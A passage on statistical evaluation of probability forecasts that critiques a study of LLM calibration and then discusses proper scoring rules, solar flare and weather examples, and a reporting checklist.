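Much of the design is sound. The study used the same questions, prompt and bins for all the models and did not recalibrate any of them. It also reports a score alongside accuracy and calibration error.

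Refusals weaken the comparison. Models sometimes declined to answer, mostly because they would not reproduce text from copyrighted books. The rule is to count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which gives an average penalty of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 never refused, while GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. If the published scores follow this rule, refusals account for about 0.035 of Nano's score of 0.133, and that part reflects a copyright policy more than calibration.

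ffrench-Constant and colleagues' main conclusion is that Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate. They base this on the Brier score, which also measures discrimination, and both models score 0.103 to three decimals. GPT-5 Standard has the lowest ECE. However, a calibrated model with 200 evenly spread predictions would have an ECE of about 0.07 from noise alone, and somewhat less if many predictions were near 1. The top models' calibration errors may therefore be mostly noise.

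The published margins of error are standard deviations over three runs of the same 200 questions, so they measure how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how the ranking would change with other questions. If a model's squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2, their average over 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.014, as large as the gap between the first and fourth rows. A paired bootstrap over questions might separate these models, but the study does not report one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, is clearly worse than the others.

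The largest problem is that each model is scored on a different event, namely whether its own answer is right. A model that deliberately answered every question wrong and stated 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score of 0. The different events also affect the comparison when no model does this. Always stating one's own accuracy as the confidence would give a Brier score of 0.143 at Gemini's accuracy, 0.182 at Claude's and 0.208 at the volunteer's. The volunteer improved on that baseline by 0.103, Claude by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so the volunteer was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, allowing for miscalibration. Asking for a probability for each of the four options would give all the models the same target, and a Brier score over the four probabilities would then reward both knowledge and honest confidence.

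### A proper score first, calibration second

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* argues that calibration measures should play no role in choosing a model. If one model has lower calibration error and another has higher accuracy, those two measures can't determine which to use, but a proper score can. In the solar flare example from the section on bands, the Korean agency's forecasts looked well calibrated and the Belgian observatory's clearly did not. Yet Dimitriadis and colleagues give Brier scores of 0.184 for the Korean forecasts and 0.172 for the Belgian ones, because the Belgian forecasts discriminated well enough to outweigh their miscalibration.

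Turtel and colleagues trained the same language model five times to forecast news events, each time with a different proper score as the reward, and tested all five versions on 965 held-out questions. The version trained on the log score had the lowest ECE, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the version trained on the Brier score, but their Brier scores were practically equal, at 0.1653 and 0.1648. In the paired bootstrap, all five versions had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model, which had 0.186. This improvement over the untrained model is well supported, but the order among the five is less certain because each version was trained only once.

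Proper scores can rank the same models differently. Trinity College Dublin's solar flare forecasts had a worse Brier score than the Korean ones, 0.193 against 0.184, but a better log loss. Theirs was 0.587, while the Korean log loss was infinite because at least one outcome occurred that had been given zero probability. The analyst should therefore choose a score that suits the use before seeing the results. The log loss is appropriate if false certainty would be a disaster.

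A Murphy diagram helps compare models when we don't know how their forecasts will be used. It plots each model's average loss at every decision threshold, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. The US agency's curve is below the Korean one at every threshold, so its forecasts are the better choice however a user weighs false alarms against missed flares.

Calibration is worth reporting separately because miscalibration is often easy to repair and poor discrimination is not. In Niamey, the raw ensemble ranks last on the Brier score but second once each forecast's miscalibration term is subtracted. The adjusted scores are 0.200 for the raw ensemble, 0.212 for climatology, 0.214 for the corrected ensemble and about 0.188 for the logistic forecast. These figures are optimistic because the isotonic curves were fitted to the test outcomes, but a forecaster who looked only at the Brier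 scores might discard the raw ensemble instead of repairing it.

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* accepts calibration measures as a diagnostic during development, but holds that they have no practical role when nobody can change the system. That goes too far, because a patient who reads a risk of 0.30 cannot choose another model and needs to know whether the event happens to 30% or 15% of such patients. Calibration should not decide how the models are ranked, but readers of individual predictions need to know it.

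### A reporting checklist

1. State the event, the date and source of the test cases, the number of cases and the number of events.
2. Score every model on the same cases, and say how missing answers count.
3. State which probability each model reports (for a Bayesian model, usually the posterior mean) and check that it refers to the same event for all of them.
4. Name the kind of calibration for models with three or more classes, and use the same kind throughout.
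5. Report a proper score, chosen in advance, next to the score of a constant base-rate forecast.
6. Give a paired interval for each difference in score that supports a conclusion, and resample whole patients, questions or hospitals.
7. Split the score into miscalibration and discrimination, by the same method for every model.
8. Draw a reliability diagram for each model, with a histogram and the same kind of band.
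9. If ECE appears, give the number and type of bins, and the value that each model would have if it were calibrated.
10. Say which models were recalibrated, by what method and on which cases, and give the results before and after.
11. Repeat the comparison on data from another time or place, and report each data set separately.
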